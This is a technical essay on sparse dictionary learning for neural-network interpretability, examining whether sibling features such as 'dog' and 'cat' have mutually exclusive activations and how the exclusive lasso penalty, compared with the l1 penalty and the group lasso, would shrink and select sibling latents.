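# Exclusive lasso and within-group competition as a model of mutually exclusive sibling features

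## Sibling features and the uniqueness problem in sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a data set as a sum of a few elements from a large shared stock. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it to break a network's internal state into parts that a person can name. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one) or each patch of an image, a layer of the network holds a list of numbers, the *activation vector*. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one position in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. Directions in the space of activation vectors often make more sense. The working hypothesis is that each feature the network tracks has its own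 direction, and that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_p d_p$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. Each $d_i$ is an *atom*, a vector of length one, and the atoms together form the *dictionary*. The coefficients $z_i$ make up the *code* of $x$. (Most authors add a constant offset, which doesn't affect what follows.) The dictionary usually has many more atoms than $x$ has entries. Bricken and colleagues, for example, worked with a layer of 512 neurons and dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. With that many atoms, the equation generally has infinitely many solutions. Only the requirement that the code be sparse, meaning that nearly all its coefficients are zero, makes it reasonable to look for a particular one.

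A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and a quick way of computing codes at the same time. Its encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The resulting numbers are the code, and the units that carry them are the SAE's *latents*. Its decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's value and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to lower a loss which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write in a general form. Without an auxiliary term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent, it is

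$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The function $S$ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ weights this penalty against the reconstruction error. Some designs have no penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so $S = 0$.

### One data set, two dictionaries

More than one dictionary can reconstruct the same data well with sparse codes. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied roughly the smallest example of this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. The example has four features in a plane. "Right" and "left" point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis and never fire together. "Up" and "down" do the same on the vertical axis. Every data point combines one feature from each pair, so a point with "right" at strength $a$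 and "up" at strength $b$ sits at $(a, b)$.

A dictionary of the four axis directions rebuilds that point as $a$ times $(1,0)$ plus $b$ times $(0,1)$. Now turn all four atoms by 45 degrees. When $a$ is at least as large as $b$,

$$(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2}$$

which is just as exact and needs no negative coefficients. The other cases follow by symmetry, and an SAE's encoder can compute either code without error. Reconstruction therefore says nothing about which dictionary to prefer. Counting nonzero coefficients says little more, since both codes have two of them unless $a$ and $b$ are equal, when the diagonal code needs only one.

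Choosing between the two codes requires a further criterion, which in Anders and colleagues' experiments was the *l1 penalty*, the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty is $a + b$ for the axis code and $\sqrt2$ times the larger of $a$ and $b$ for the diagonal code. When the strengths are equal, the diagonal code has the lower penalty (1.41 against 2 when both strengths are 1). The axis code has the lower penalty once the weaker feature falls below about 41% of the stronger. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is slightly lower for the diagonal code, at 0.94 against 1.

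The SAEs did mostly learn the diagonals, atoms that stand for combinations like "right and up", even when Anders and colleagues let three quarters of the data points carry a single feature. This is odd because the axis dictionary has the lower average l1 penalty on such a mixture (0.63 against 0.77, with the same uniform strengths). More of the SAEs found the axes there, though not reliably, so the training process, rather than the penalty, is probably partly responsible.

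A few weeks earlier, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) made the point more generally. If two features often occur together, one atom for the pair incurs a smaller l1 penalty than two atoms firing together. An SAE with a limited number of atoms may therefore use them for common pairs and have none left for rarer features.

### Identifiability

A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. These exceptions are harmless because a matching change in the code offsets any reordering, sign flip or rescaling of the atoms. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) formally define a data set as having a unique sparse coding if all ways of coding it with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients per data point are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

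When $k = 1$, each data point is a multiple of a single atom. If no two atoms lie along the same line, one nonzero data point per atom is enough to determine the dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its atoms. Any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data with $k = 1$ must also have an atom along each of those lines, so it has no atoms left over.

When more than one atom is active, uniqueness requires two kinds of condition. The first is a condition on the atoms, which must never let two different sparse codes produce the same activation vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a sufficient condition based on the *spark*, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2k$, every code with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients is unique. The example in the plane doesn't meet this condition, since any three vectors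 in a plane are linearly dependent.

The other condition is that the data must contain the atoms in enough different combinations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that the atoms are well separated in a suitable sense and that every combination of $K$ of them appears with sufficiently varied coefficients. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size then reconstructs the data exactly with codes as sparse, that no dictionary of any size does so with sparser codes, and that a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many coefficients.

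If dog and cat never fire together, the data lack every combination that contains both. Mutual exclusivity alone therefore removes some of the combinations this theorem requires. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows many combinations to be missing, provided (among other conditions) that for each atom, the combinations containing it have only that atom in common.

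*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls SAEs identifiable if two of them, trained independently on unlimited data from one source, end up with nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. TopK SAEs fell short of this standard in tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and similar atoms did not guarantee similar codes. Paired atoms from separately trained SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean identical directions), but the sets of active latents overlapped by only about 40%.

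In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, though SAEs with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones did. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of features. Peng and colleagues started from small dictionaries, which on their theory hold mostly common features, and found that common features were the most likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in two large dictionaries, including many rare ones.

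### Parents, children and siblings

One relation between features breaks the condition on the data. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the *parent* of another, its *child*, if the parent fires whenever the child fires. For example, "animal" is a parent of "dog", "cat" and "horse". Dog, cat and horse are *siblings* because they share this parent.

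In practice, co-firing alone is weak evidence that one latent is the parent of another. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that also fired faintly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A rule based only on co-firing would make the political latent a child of the time latent.

Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails for dog. Every combination that contains dog also contains animal, so those combinations share the pair, not just dog. The condition is only sufficient, so its failure alone does not prove that the dictionary is ambiguous, but Peng and colleagues show the ambiguity directly. One can subtract any positive multiple of the parent's direction from the child's atom and compensate with a larger parent coefficient. The reconstruction stays the same, and each feature still fires on the same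 inputs. They point this out for families in which exactly one child fires at a time, that is, for exclusive siblings.

Two failures of SAEs involve such families. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE, as when "algebra" and "geometry" replace "math". In *absorption*, a term introduced by Chanin and colleagues, a child's atom takes in the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops firing whenever the child is present. In the case they traced, a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word encoded the initial S instead.

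### What the l1 penalty and the group lasso take for granted

Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2013), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, survey penalties that build in expectations about which coefficients are nonzero together. The l1 penalty is the plain one:

$$\|z\|_1 = |z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_p|$$

The *group lasso* first sorts the coefficients into groups $g$, then adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups:

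$$\sum_g \|z_g\|_2, \qquad \|z_g\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in g} z_i^2}$$

The two penalties differ in how much they increase when a second sibling becomes active. If dog, cat and horse form one group and only dog is active, with coefficient 1, raising cat from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the l1 penalty, the same as if dog were inactive. The l1 penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages particular features from firing together. Under the group lasso, the same change adds only $\sqrt{1.01} - 1$, or about 0.005, compared with 0.1 if the rest of the group were inactive. The group lasso thus favours activating members of the same group together. This suits variables that belong together, such as neighbouring points in a brain scan, but it is the opposite of what siblings need, if siblings really do exclude one another.

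The group lasso also fails to distinguish the axis code from the diagonal code in the plane example. If all four atoms are in one group, both codes of $(a,b)$ have length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, because rotating a set of perpendicular directions does not change the length of a vector described in them. The penalty is therefore the same for both codes at every data point. The l1 penalty breaks this tie, but the result depends on how strong the features are when they occur together, which is not obviously a fact about the directions the network uses.

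A penalty could instead weigh more heavily on the second sibling once the first is active. The *exclusive lasso* does this by taking half the sum, over groups, of each group's squared l1 norm. SAEs already use penalties of this kind, though not always for siblings. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) combines one with a group penalty, and its groups are regions of an image that compete for each latent.

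### The argument from exclusivity

The case for using such a penalty on siblings rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Sibling concepts exclude one another. No animal is both a dog and a cat.
2. Their activations therefore exclude one another too: in the code of any one activation vector, at most one of the siblings has a nonzero coefficient. The "therefore" needs defending. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires, and the two sets need not coincide. Nor can synthetic data settle the matter where the designers put exclusivity in by hand. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark does this for all siblings: if several would fire at once, the program picks a winner at random and silences the others.
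3. The groups of siblings are known beforehand, or an SAE can learn them from the data.
4. A prior with exclusivity built in settles the choices that the l1 penalty and the group lasso leave open, and settles them in favour of the directions the network itself uses.

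## What it means for siblings to be mutually exclusive

The second premise follows from the first only if dog and cat exclude one another in the same sense in both. There are at least three senses to keep apart:

1. *Exclusive concepts*, as in the first premise: at most one of the concepts is true of any one thing.
2. *Exclusive labels*: at most one of the labels applies to any one token. Someone who marks each token with the animal it names never needs two marks.
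3. *Exclusive activations*, as in the second premise: for any two siblings $i$ and $j$, $z_i z_j = 0$ on every input.

Even if two concepts are exclusive, their labels may not be, because one token can concern several things. If a story has introduced a dog and a cat, the word "pets" in "she fed her pets" is about both. Exclusive labels don't guarantee exclusive activations either, because a label records the correct answer, while a coefficient is computed and may be graded, wrong or unsettled. Activations can also be exclusive when the concepts are not. Latents for camels and for snow might never fire together on some data set, even though a camel can stand in snow.

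A penalty on the code acts only on its coefficients, so the argument depends on sibling features having mutually exclusive activations. Mutually exclusive concepts or labels matter only as evidence that the activations are exclusive.

### At most one, or exactly one

"Exactly one" is a stronger condition than "at most one" because it also requires the siblings to cover every case. Dog, cat and horse do not cover all animals, so a token about a goat should activate the parent and none of the three. A word like "creature" should do the same. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, allow a parent to fire alone if the hierarchy lacks the right child or if the input shows the parent only in a generic form.

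Siblings can also cover their parent without being mutually exclusive. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a series of SAEs of increasing size and assigns latents in each one to parents in the next smaller one. The loss includes the squared distance between the parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. That distance is zero only if the children together reproduce the parent's whole contribution, which requires at least one child to fire whenever the parent does, but this term does not prevent several from firing at once.

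The difference affects whether a dictionary needs an atom for the parent. If the parent always appears with exactly one child, and always at the same strength relative to that child, the dictionary can drop the parent's atom and add its direction to each child's. The goat token prevents this because the parent's direction appears there without any child's.

### Hard cases

The first letter of a word is close to an ideal group. It has 26 siblings, every token that begins with a letter has exactly one of them, and numbers and punctuation marks have none. But the first letter can depend on whether the unit is the token or the word. If a tokenizer splits "underdog" into "under" and "dog", the second token begins with D but the word begins with U, and the activation vector at that token could represent both. Absorption can also stop a letter's latent from activating on particular words that begin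 with that letter, such as "short". A rule that at most one latent is active still holds in that case, but a rule that exactly one is active may not.

In "cats and dogs", the last token names only dogs. But a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) copies information forward from earlier tokens, so the vector at "dogs" can also encode that cats were just mentioned. A latent that researchers have named "dog" could therefore track either the animal the current word names, which is an exclusive label, or the animals under discussion, which can include both cats and dogs.

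A liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, is a hard case for treating "lion" and "tiger" as mutually exclusive. We can add "liger" as another sibling, which keeps the concepts exclusive by definition, or we can let "lion" and "tiger" each be partly true. A network needn't follow either convention. It might well represent a liger as some of the lion direction plus some of the tiger direction, regardless of how a zoologist would classify the animal.

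In "The dog chased the cat until it was exhausted," the word "it" refers to one animal, so both the concepts and the labels are exclusive. The sentence doesn't make clear which animal.

### Mixtures of exclusive possibilities

The pronoun leads to the main objection to the second premise. A network that predicts the next token usually achieves a lower loss by weighing the continuations for a dog against those for a cat than by committing to one of them. Suppose the context makes the dog 60% likely and the cat 40%, and the activation vector contains

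$$0.6\, d_{\text{dog}} + 0.4\, d_{\text{cat}}$$

If the two atoms are perpendicular, the squared length of this part is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$. A code that may use only one sibling keeps the dog atom and leaves an error of 0.16, or 31% of the total. With eight equally likely siblings, the error would be seven eighths of the total. A one-atom code can avoid this error only by adding an atom for the mixture, which stands for neither animal.

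Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, showed that small transformers do hold mixtures like this. They generated training sequences with a hidden Markov model, a process that is always in exactly one of several hidden states, moves between them at random and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer sees only the tokens. The observer keeps a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each state, and updates it when a token $x$ arrives:

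$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry in the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator rescales the new list, called the *belief state*, so that it sums to one. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the system is in one of the states.

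The belief states of a process called Mess3 form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final activation vectors to the ideal belief states, and recovered the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting. In Mess3 any state can follow any other and emit any token, so all three probabilities always stay above zero. The hidden states are mutually exclusive, but a code with one atom per state and the probabilities as coefficients would have three nonzero entries at every token.

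A network can also represent several such mixtures at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes simultaneously and merged their outputs into single tokens. Representing every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief for each process takes only 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activation vectors. This result supports the use of groups, since each set of alternatives had its own subspace, but each subspace contained a graded belief rather than a single choice.

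Those sequences were artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, wrote documents while a program added one of eight unrelated SAE atoms to its activation vectors. At each token the program kept the current atom with 95% probability and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. A linear map from the transformer's best layer recovered about half of the variance in the ideal belief over the eight atoms ($R^2 = 0.49$). Exactly one atom was in use at any moment, but even an ideal observer who knew the full set-up could name it only 76% of the time. The linear map's top choice was right 58% of the time.

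All three experiments recovered the beliefs by regression, which doesn't show that an SAE would have latents for the individual possibilities. More direct evidence comes from *garden-path sentences*, whose opening words suggest a reading that the rest of the sentence may rule out. In "While the vet watched the dog slept", the noun "dog" looks like the object of "watched" but turns out to be the subject of "slept", and it can't be both. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that, in both types of sentence tested, more than half of a language model's SAE latents for each reading fired at the ambiguous point. These latents are inactive on almost all other input, so their firing is unlikely to be an accident.

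### Convex mixtures in vision models

Uncertainty is not the only possible source of mixtures. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the mixtures express resemblance. The subject is DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and the proposal is that each image patch combines a few choices such as "a rabbit among animals", "brown among colours" and "fluffy among textures". In symbols,

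$$x = \sum_{g \in S} \sum_{i \in g} z_i a_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \in g} z_i = 1 \ \text{ for each } g \in S$$

Each group $g$ contains landmark vectors $a_i$, which Fel and colleagues call archetypes, and $S$ is the small set of groups active for this patch. Within an active group, the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the group's contribution is a *convex mixture*, a point in the solid shape whose corners are among the archetypes.

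If the proposal is right, it counts against using an exclusive penalty, because a few groups are active and several members of each may be active at once, a pattern the group lasso favours. Exclusivity is still possible when a patch sits exactly on one archetype, since only one weight in that group is then nonzero, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect this of most patches.

Fel and colleagues support this idea with an argument from the network's architecture. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it reads, with positive weights that sum to one. Its output is therefore a convex mixture of those vectors, and the network adds up the outputs of its heads. This is correct, but the vectors change with the image, so the argument doesn't by itself establish that the corners of the mixture are fixed archetypes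 like "rabbit" and "fox".

The experiments are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. About ten archetypes per image matched the reconstruction error of an SAE with 32,000 atoms and eight active latents per patch, but the comparison is uneven because the archetypes are specific to one image, while the SAE's dictionary has to work for all images. Straight lines between two patches' vectors soon left the region where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed inside it. This is consistent with a sum of convex mixtures, but also with other curved or branching arrangements.

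Mixtures would also make the groups harder to recover. Fel and colleagues point out that the same set of activation vectors can generally arise from different collections of groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the set of all sums of one point from a triangle and one point from the same triangle turned upside down. It is also the set of all sums of one point from each of three line segments. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether there are two groups of three siblings or three groups of two.

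### How common mixtures are

A defender of the second premise can accept all this and reply that mixtures are rare, or that they sharpen until one sibling dominates. For example, suppose "it" is equally likely to mean the dog or the cat, and each later token is three times as probable under the dog reading as under the cat reading. The probability of the dog rises to 75% after one such token, 90% after two and 96% after three. The cat's share never reaches zero, but an SAE's encoder can still turn the cat feature off, because a negative offset removes any coefficient too small to overcome it. The siblings could then be mutually exclusive in the SAE's code even if they are only approximately so in the network.

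How fast this happens depends on how much evidence each token provides. Jerpelea estimates that a token of the steered text carried 0.05 to 0.1 nats (natural-logarithm units of information) about the active atom. Singling out one of eight equally likely atoms takes $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, which at that rate requires very roughly 20 to 40 tokens. The atom changed every 20 tokens on average, so the experiment almost guaranteed lasting uncertainty. By contrast, the word "dog" settles the species at once. Mixtures are therefore probably uncommon at tokens that name an animal and much more common at pronouns, ambiguous words and vague hints about the topic.

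Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief-like mixtures in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B. Levinson grouped the atoms of an existing SAE by direction, once into 512 clusters and once into 768, and kept 13 clusters whose combined output seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. Such a shape can arise without a mixture if different latents cover different regions of it, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the network's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did.

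It did so for 5 of the 13 clusters on at least one of two sets of samples, and for none of the three random control clusters. In the other eight, a single latent did at least as well, which Levinson interprets as a sign that these clusters represent discrete distinctions already captured by one dominant latent. Both sides can cite this result. The 13 clusters were the most promising candidates from a large search, so 5 in 13 is not an estimate of how often groups of siblings form mixtures in general.

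One of the five clusters seemed to track grammatical person, with first, second and third person at its corners. Near the corners, position in the triangle predicted better than the best latent (average $R^2$ of 0.27 versus 0.22). In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, position predicted nothing and the best latent explained about 9% of the variance. The case for mixtures is therefore weak for this group, which is about as close to a mutually exclusive set as any in natural language.

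The separate conjecture that beliefs sharpen from one layer to the next has less support. In Mess3, the full belief was still present in the last layer, where the network makes its prediction. For another process, RRXOR, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief only from all layers together. Different belief states in RRXOR can imply the same next-token probabilities, and the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between such states. The information about hidden states therefore varies with depth, but losing a distinction between two beliefs does not by itself move either of them towards certainty.

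### Measuring overlap

To find out whether latents exclude one another, one has to count how often they fire together. The *Jaccard overlap* of two latents is the number of inputs on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_i + n_j - n_{\text{both}}}$$

The first measure ranges from 0 for latents that never fire together to 1 for latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. The second measure is the ratio of the number of inputs on which two latents fire together to the number expected by chance. If the latents fire independently on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ inputs, the expected number is about $n_i n_j / N$. The ratio is above 1 when the latents fire together more often than chance and below 1 when they do so less often.

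Suppose that among 10,000 tokens the animal latent fires on 500, dog on 200 of those, cat on 100 of those, and dog and cat together on 10. The Jaccard overlap of dog and cat is $10/290$, or about 0.03, which looks close to exclusive. But if the two were independent across the whole text, they would fire together on only $200 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 2$ tokens, so they fire together five times as often as chance predicts. Within the 500 animal tokens, independence predicts $200 \times 100 / 500 = 40$ joint firings, and the actual 10 is a quarter of that. Dog and cat fire together more often than chance across the whole text because both belong to passages about animals, but less often than chance when their parent is active. The comparison within the parent is the relevant one for siblings.

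Testing whether rare latents are mutually exclusive takes a lot of data. If dog and cat had never fired together on these 10,000 tokens, that would be weak evidence of exclusivity, because independent latents with the same frequencies would never fire together in about 13% of samples this size.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a rescaled version of the ratio called *normalised pointwise mutual information*. This is the logarithm of the ratio divided by minus the logarithm of the joint frequency. It is 1 for latents that always fire together, 0 for independent latents and −1 for latents that never fire together. In the example, it is 0.23 over the whole text and −0.35 within the parent. The study counted latents as co-occurring if they fired anywhere in the same document. This suits its purpose of finding unexpected correlations in a corpus, but a document about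 pets would count as an overlap of dog and cat even if no single token activated both.

The threshold for "firing" also affects the count. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that was active on 20% of tokens and so appeared to be a parent of many unrelated latents. There is no reason to expect the siblings under such a parent to be exclusive in any sense.

### Overlap among learned latents

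Grandien and colleagues measured sibling overlap directly. They trained six types of SAE on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using one activation vector per image, and on image patches in the language model Gemma-4 E2B. Most of these SAEs have no built-in hierarchy. For those, the researchers made one latent the parent of another if it was active for at least 90% of the child's firing, weighted by how strongly the child fired. They then computed the Jaccard overlap between siblings for the two image models. About 1,700 latents on CLIP and 700 on DINOv2 had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

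Both figures come from a single type of SAE, which learns to reconstruct the same input at several levels of sparsity at once. Its hierarchy held about 3,300 latents on CLIP and 2,000 on DINOv2, so the overlapping ones made up roughly half and a third of them. In the other types for which the comparison was possible, the average overlap was far lower:

| SAE type | Average sibling overlap, CLIP | Average sibling overlap, DINOv2 |
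|---|---|---|
| Nested sparsity levels | 0.320 | 0.214 |
| TopK | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| Nested dictionaries | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Separate groups of latents, each with its own sparsity weight | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Built-in hierarchy, one child per active parent | 0.000 | 0.021 |

The SAEs in each column describe the same activation vectors, so the vectors alone can't explain why average sibling overlap is 0.32 for one type of SAE and 0.02 for another. The overlap depends largely on the SAE, so these figures are poor evidence of whether features in CLIP are mutually exclusive. The bottom row in particular reflects a design that keeps only one child per active parent.

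Even an overlap of 0.024 is not especially low for such sparse codes. Each of these SAEs had about 6,144 latents, and 64 of them (roughly 1%) fired on each image. Two independent latents that each fire on 1% of images have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005. The TopK siblings on CLIP may therefore fire together more often than chance, like dog and cat in the example. The exact baseline depends on how often those particular latents fire.

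The siblings in this study also need not be mutually exclusive concepts. One parent for chickens had children for roosters, hens and eggs, which can all appear in one photograph, and Grandien and colleagues give "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" as natural children of "tennis". They also suggest that latents with an overlap above 0.5 may be redundant, meaning near-copies of one feature. Two copies of a dog latent would constantly fire together even if dogs and cats were mutually exclusive.

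Some siblings may be near-copies of each other, because learned latents don't match concepts one to one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs and similar methods on known concepts and found that each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. If several latents share the concept "dog", they should fire together, while any one of them should exclude the latents for "cat". Counting latents that share a parent doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of pair.

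In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-occurrence among SAE latents in the language models GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b. Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than chance. Some clusters were compositional, with each latent contributing a different part of the meaning, and the abstract reports that others help resolve ambiguity. Ambiguous cases are where one would expect exclusive siblings to fire together.

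Wider SAEs had lower rates of co-occurrence and smaller clusters. This fits the reply that mixtures are rare and that small SAEs exaggerate them. But a wider SAE also has room for separate latents for particular mixtures, which would reduce co-firing without making the network's own representation more exclusive.

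## The exclusive lasso: definition, behaviour and guarantees

Sibling overlap depends heavily on the design of the SAE, so a designer who wants exclusive siblings can try changing the penalty. The exclusive lasso is the best-studied candidate. It comes from signal processing and statistics, where the groups and, more importantly, the dictionary are usually given in advance.

### Origin and formula

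The penalty has two names because it has two origins. Sound engineers often describe a recording by coefficients indexed by time and frequency, and large coefficients tend to come in patterns. Kowalski (2009), in *Sparse regression using mixed norms*, studied penalties that apply one norm within each group of coefficients and another across the groups, which links coefficients that the l1 penalty treats separately. Kowalski and Torrésani (2009), in *Sparsity and persistence*, gave the name *elitist lasso* to the version with the l1 norm within each group and the Euclidean norm across groups. It sets most coefficients in a group to zero and keeps only those that stand out.

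Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010) introduced the name *exclusive lasso* in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*. Multi-task learning trains several related predictors together, and they used it to sort documents into categories. Unlike the group lasso, their penalty is meant for variables that "compete with each other".

For a code $z$ whose coefficients fall into groups $g$, the penalty is

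$$P(z) = \frac12 \sum_g \Big(\sum_{i\in g}|z_i|\Big)^2$$

Multiplying out the square for one group gives

$$\frac12\Big(\sum_{i\in g}|z_i|\Big)^2 = \frac12\sum_{i\in g} z_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in g}} |z_i|\,|z_j|$$

The squared coefficients are an ordinary *ridge* penalty, which shrinks each coefficient in proportion to its size and never sets one exactly to zero. All of the competition is in the products of pairs, which vanish when at most one sibling is active. (A penalty could also consist of the products alone.)

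The dog and cat example from the comparison of the l1 penalty and the group lasso shows the effect. If dog is active with coefficient 1, raising cat from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.105 to the exclusive lasso penalty. If the rest of the group is inactive, the same change adds only 0.005. For the group lasso, these figures were roughly reversed.

Campbell and Allen (2017), in *Within group variable selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, draw the penalty's *unit ball*, the set of codes whose penalty stays under a fixed limit. Suppose dog and cat form one group and "brown" belongs to another. The ball is then

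$$(|z_{\text{dog}}|+|z_{\text{cat}}|)^2 + z_{\text{brown}}^2 \le 1$$

A slice through the dog and cat axes is a diamond with a corner on each axis, while a slice through the dog and brown axes is a disc. The best code within the ball often lies at a corner or on a sharp edge, where some coefficient is exactly zero. Dog or cat can be set to zero this way, but the ball is smooth in the direction of brown, so the penalty does not favour an exact zero for a group with one member. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Campbell and Allen (2015) note that the penalty is plain ridge if every coefficient has its own group, and the square of the l1 norm if all coefficients share one group.

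### The shrinkage step

The behaviour of the penalty is easiest to see when the atoms are perpendicular. The best code then depends only on the inner products $a_i = d_i^\top x$ of the atoms with the activation vector, and each group can be solved separately by minimising

$$\frac12\sum_i (z_i-a_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_i |z_i|\Big)^2$$

Take all the inputs $a_i$ to be nonnegative, and write $s$ for the sum of the coefficients in the solution. Setting the derivative to zero for a coefficient that stays active gives $z_i = a_i - \lambda s$, so every survivor loses the same amount. If there are $k$ survivors and their inputs sum to $A$, adding up their equations gives $s = A - k\lambda s$. Therefore

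$$s = \frac{A}{1+\lambda k}, \qquad z_i = a_i - \frac{\lambda A}{1+\lambda k}$$

An input no larger than this loss is set to zero. To find the inputs that stay nonzero, one sorts them all, starts with the largest, and adds the next one as long as it exceeds the loss computed from those already included. Campbell and Allen write that this step has no closed form and approximate it by updating one coefficient at a time, but Kowalski and Torrésani had already given the exact solution by sorting.

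With inputs $a = (3, 2, 0.5)$ for dog, cat and horse, and $\lambda = 1$, dog would lose $3/2 = 1.5$ if it were the only survivor. Cat's input is larger than 1.5, so cat survives too. With both active, $A = 5$ and each loses $5/3$, or about 1.67. Horse's input is smaller than that, so horse is removed and the result is $(1.33, 0.33, 0)$. With $\lambda = 2$, dog alone would lose $2 \times 3/3 = 2$, which equals cat's input, so cat is removed as well.

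| Penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive lasso | (1.33, 0.33, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| l1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Group lasso | (2.18, 1.45, 0.36) | (1.35, 0.90, 0.23) |

The group lasso multiplies the whole group by one factor, so it preserves the ratios between siblings and removes either all three or none.

How strong must the exclusive lasso be to leave a single winner? If $a_1$ is the largest input and $a_2$ the second largest, the runner-up disappears once

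$$\lambda \ge \frac{a_2}{a_1-a_2}$$

When $\lambda$ is just large enough to set the smaller coefficient to zero, the winner's coefficient has shrunk to $a_1 - a_2$. The closer $a_2$ is to $a_1$, the larger $\lambda$ must be and the less of the winner's coefficient remains. With inputs of 3 and 2.9, for example, $\lambda$ has to reach 29, and the winner's coefficient falls from 3 to 0.1.

If the inputs are equal, no value of $\lambda$ separates them. For example, two inputs of 1 both shrink to $1/(1+2\lambda)$. Campbell and Allen use this case to show that their method cannot guarantee one variable per group, though they consider it relatively rare in practice. It may be less rare for sibling features, since pronouns that could equally well refer to either of two nouns, such as "the dog" or "the cat", are common in English.

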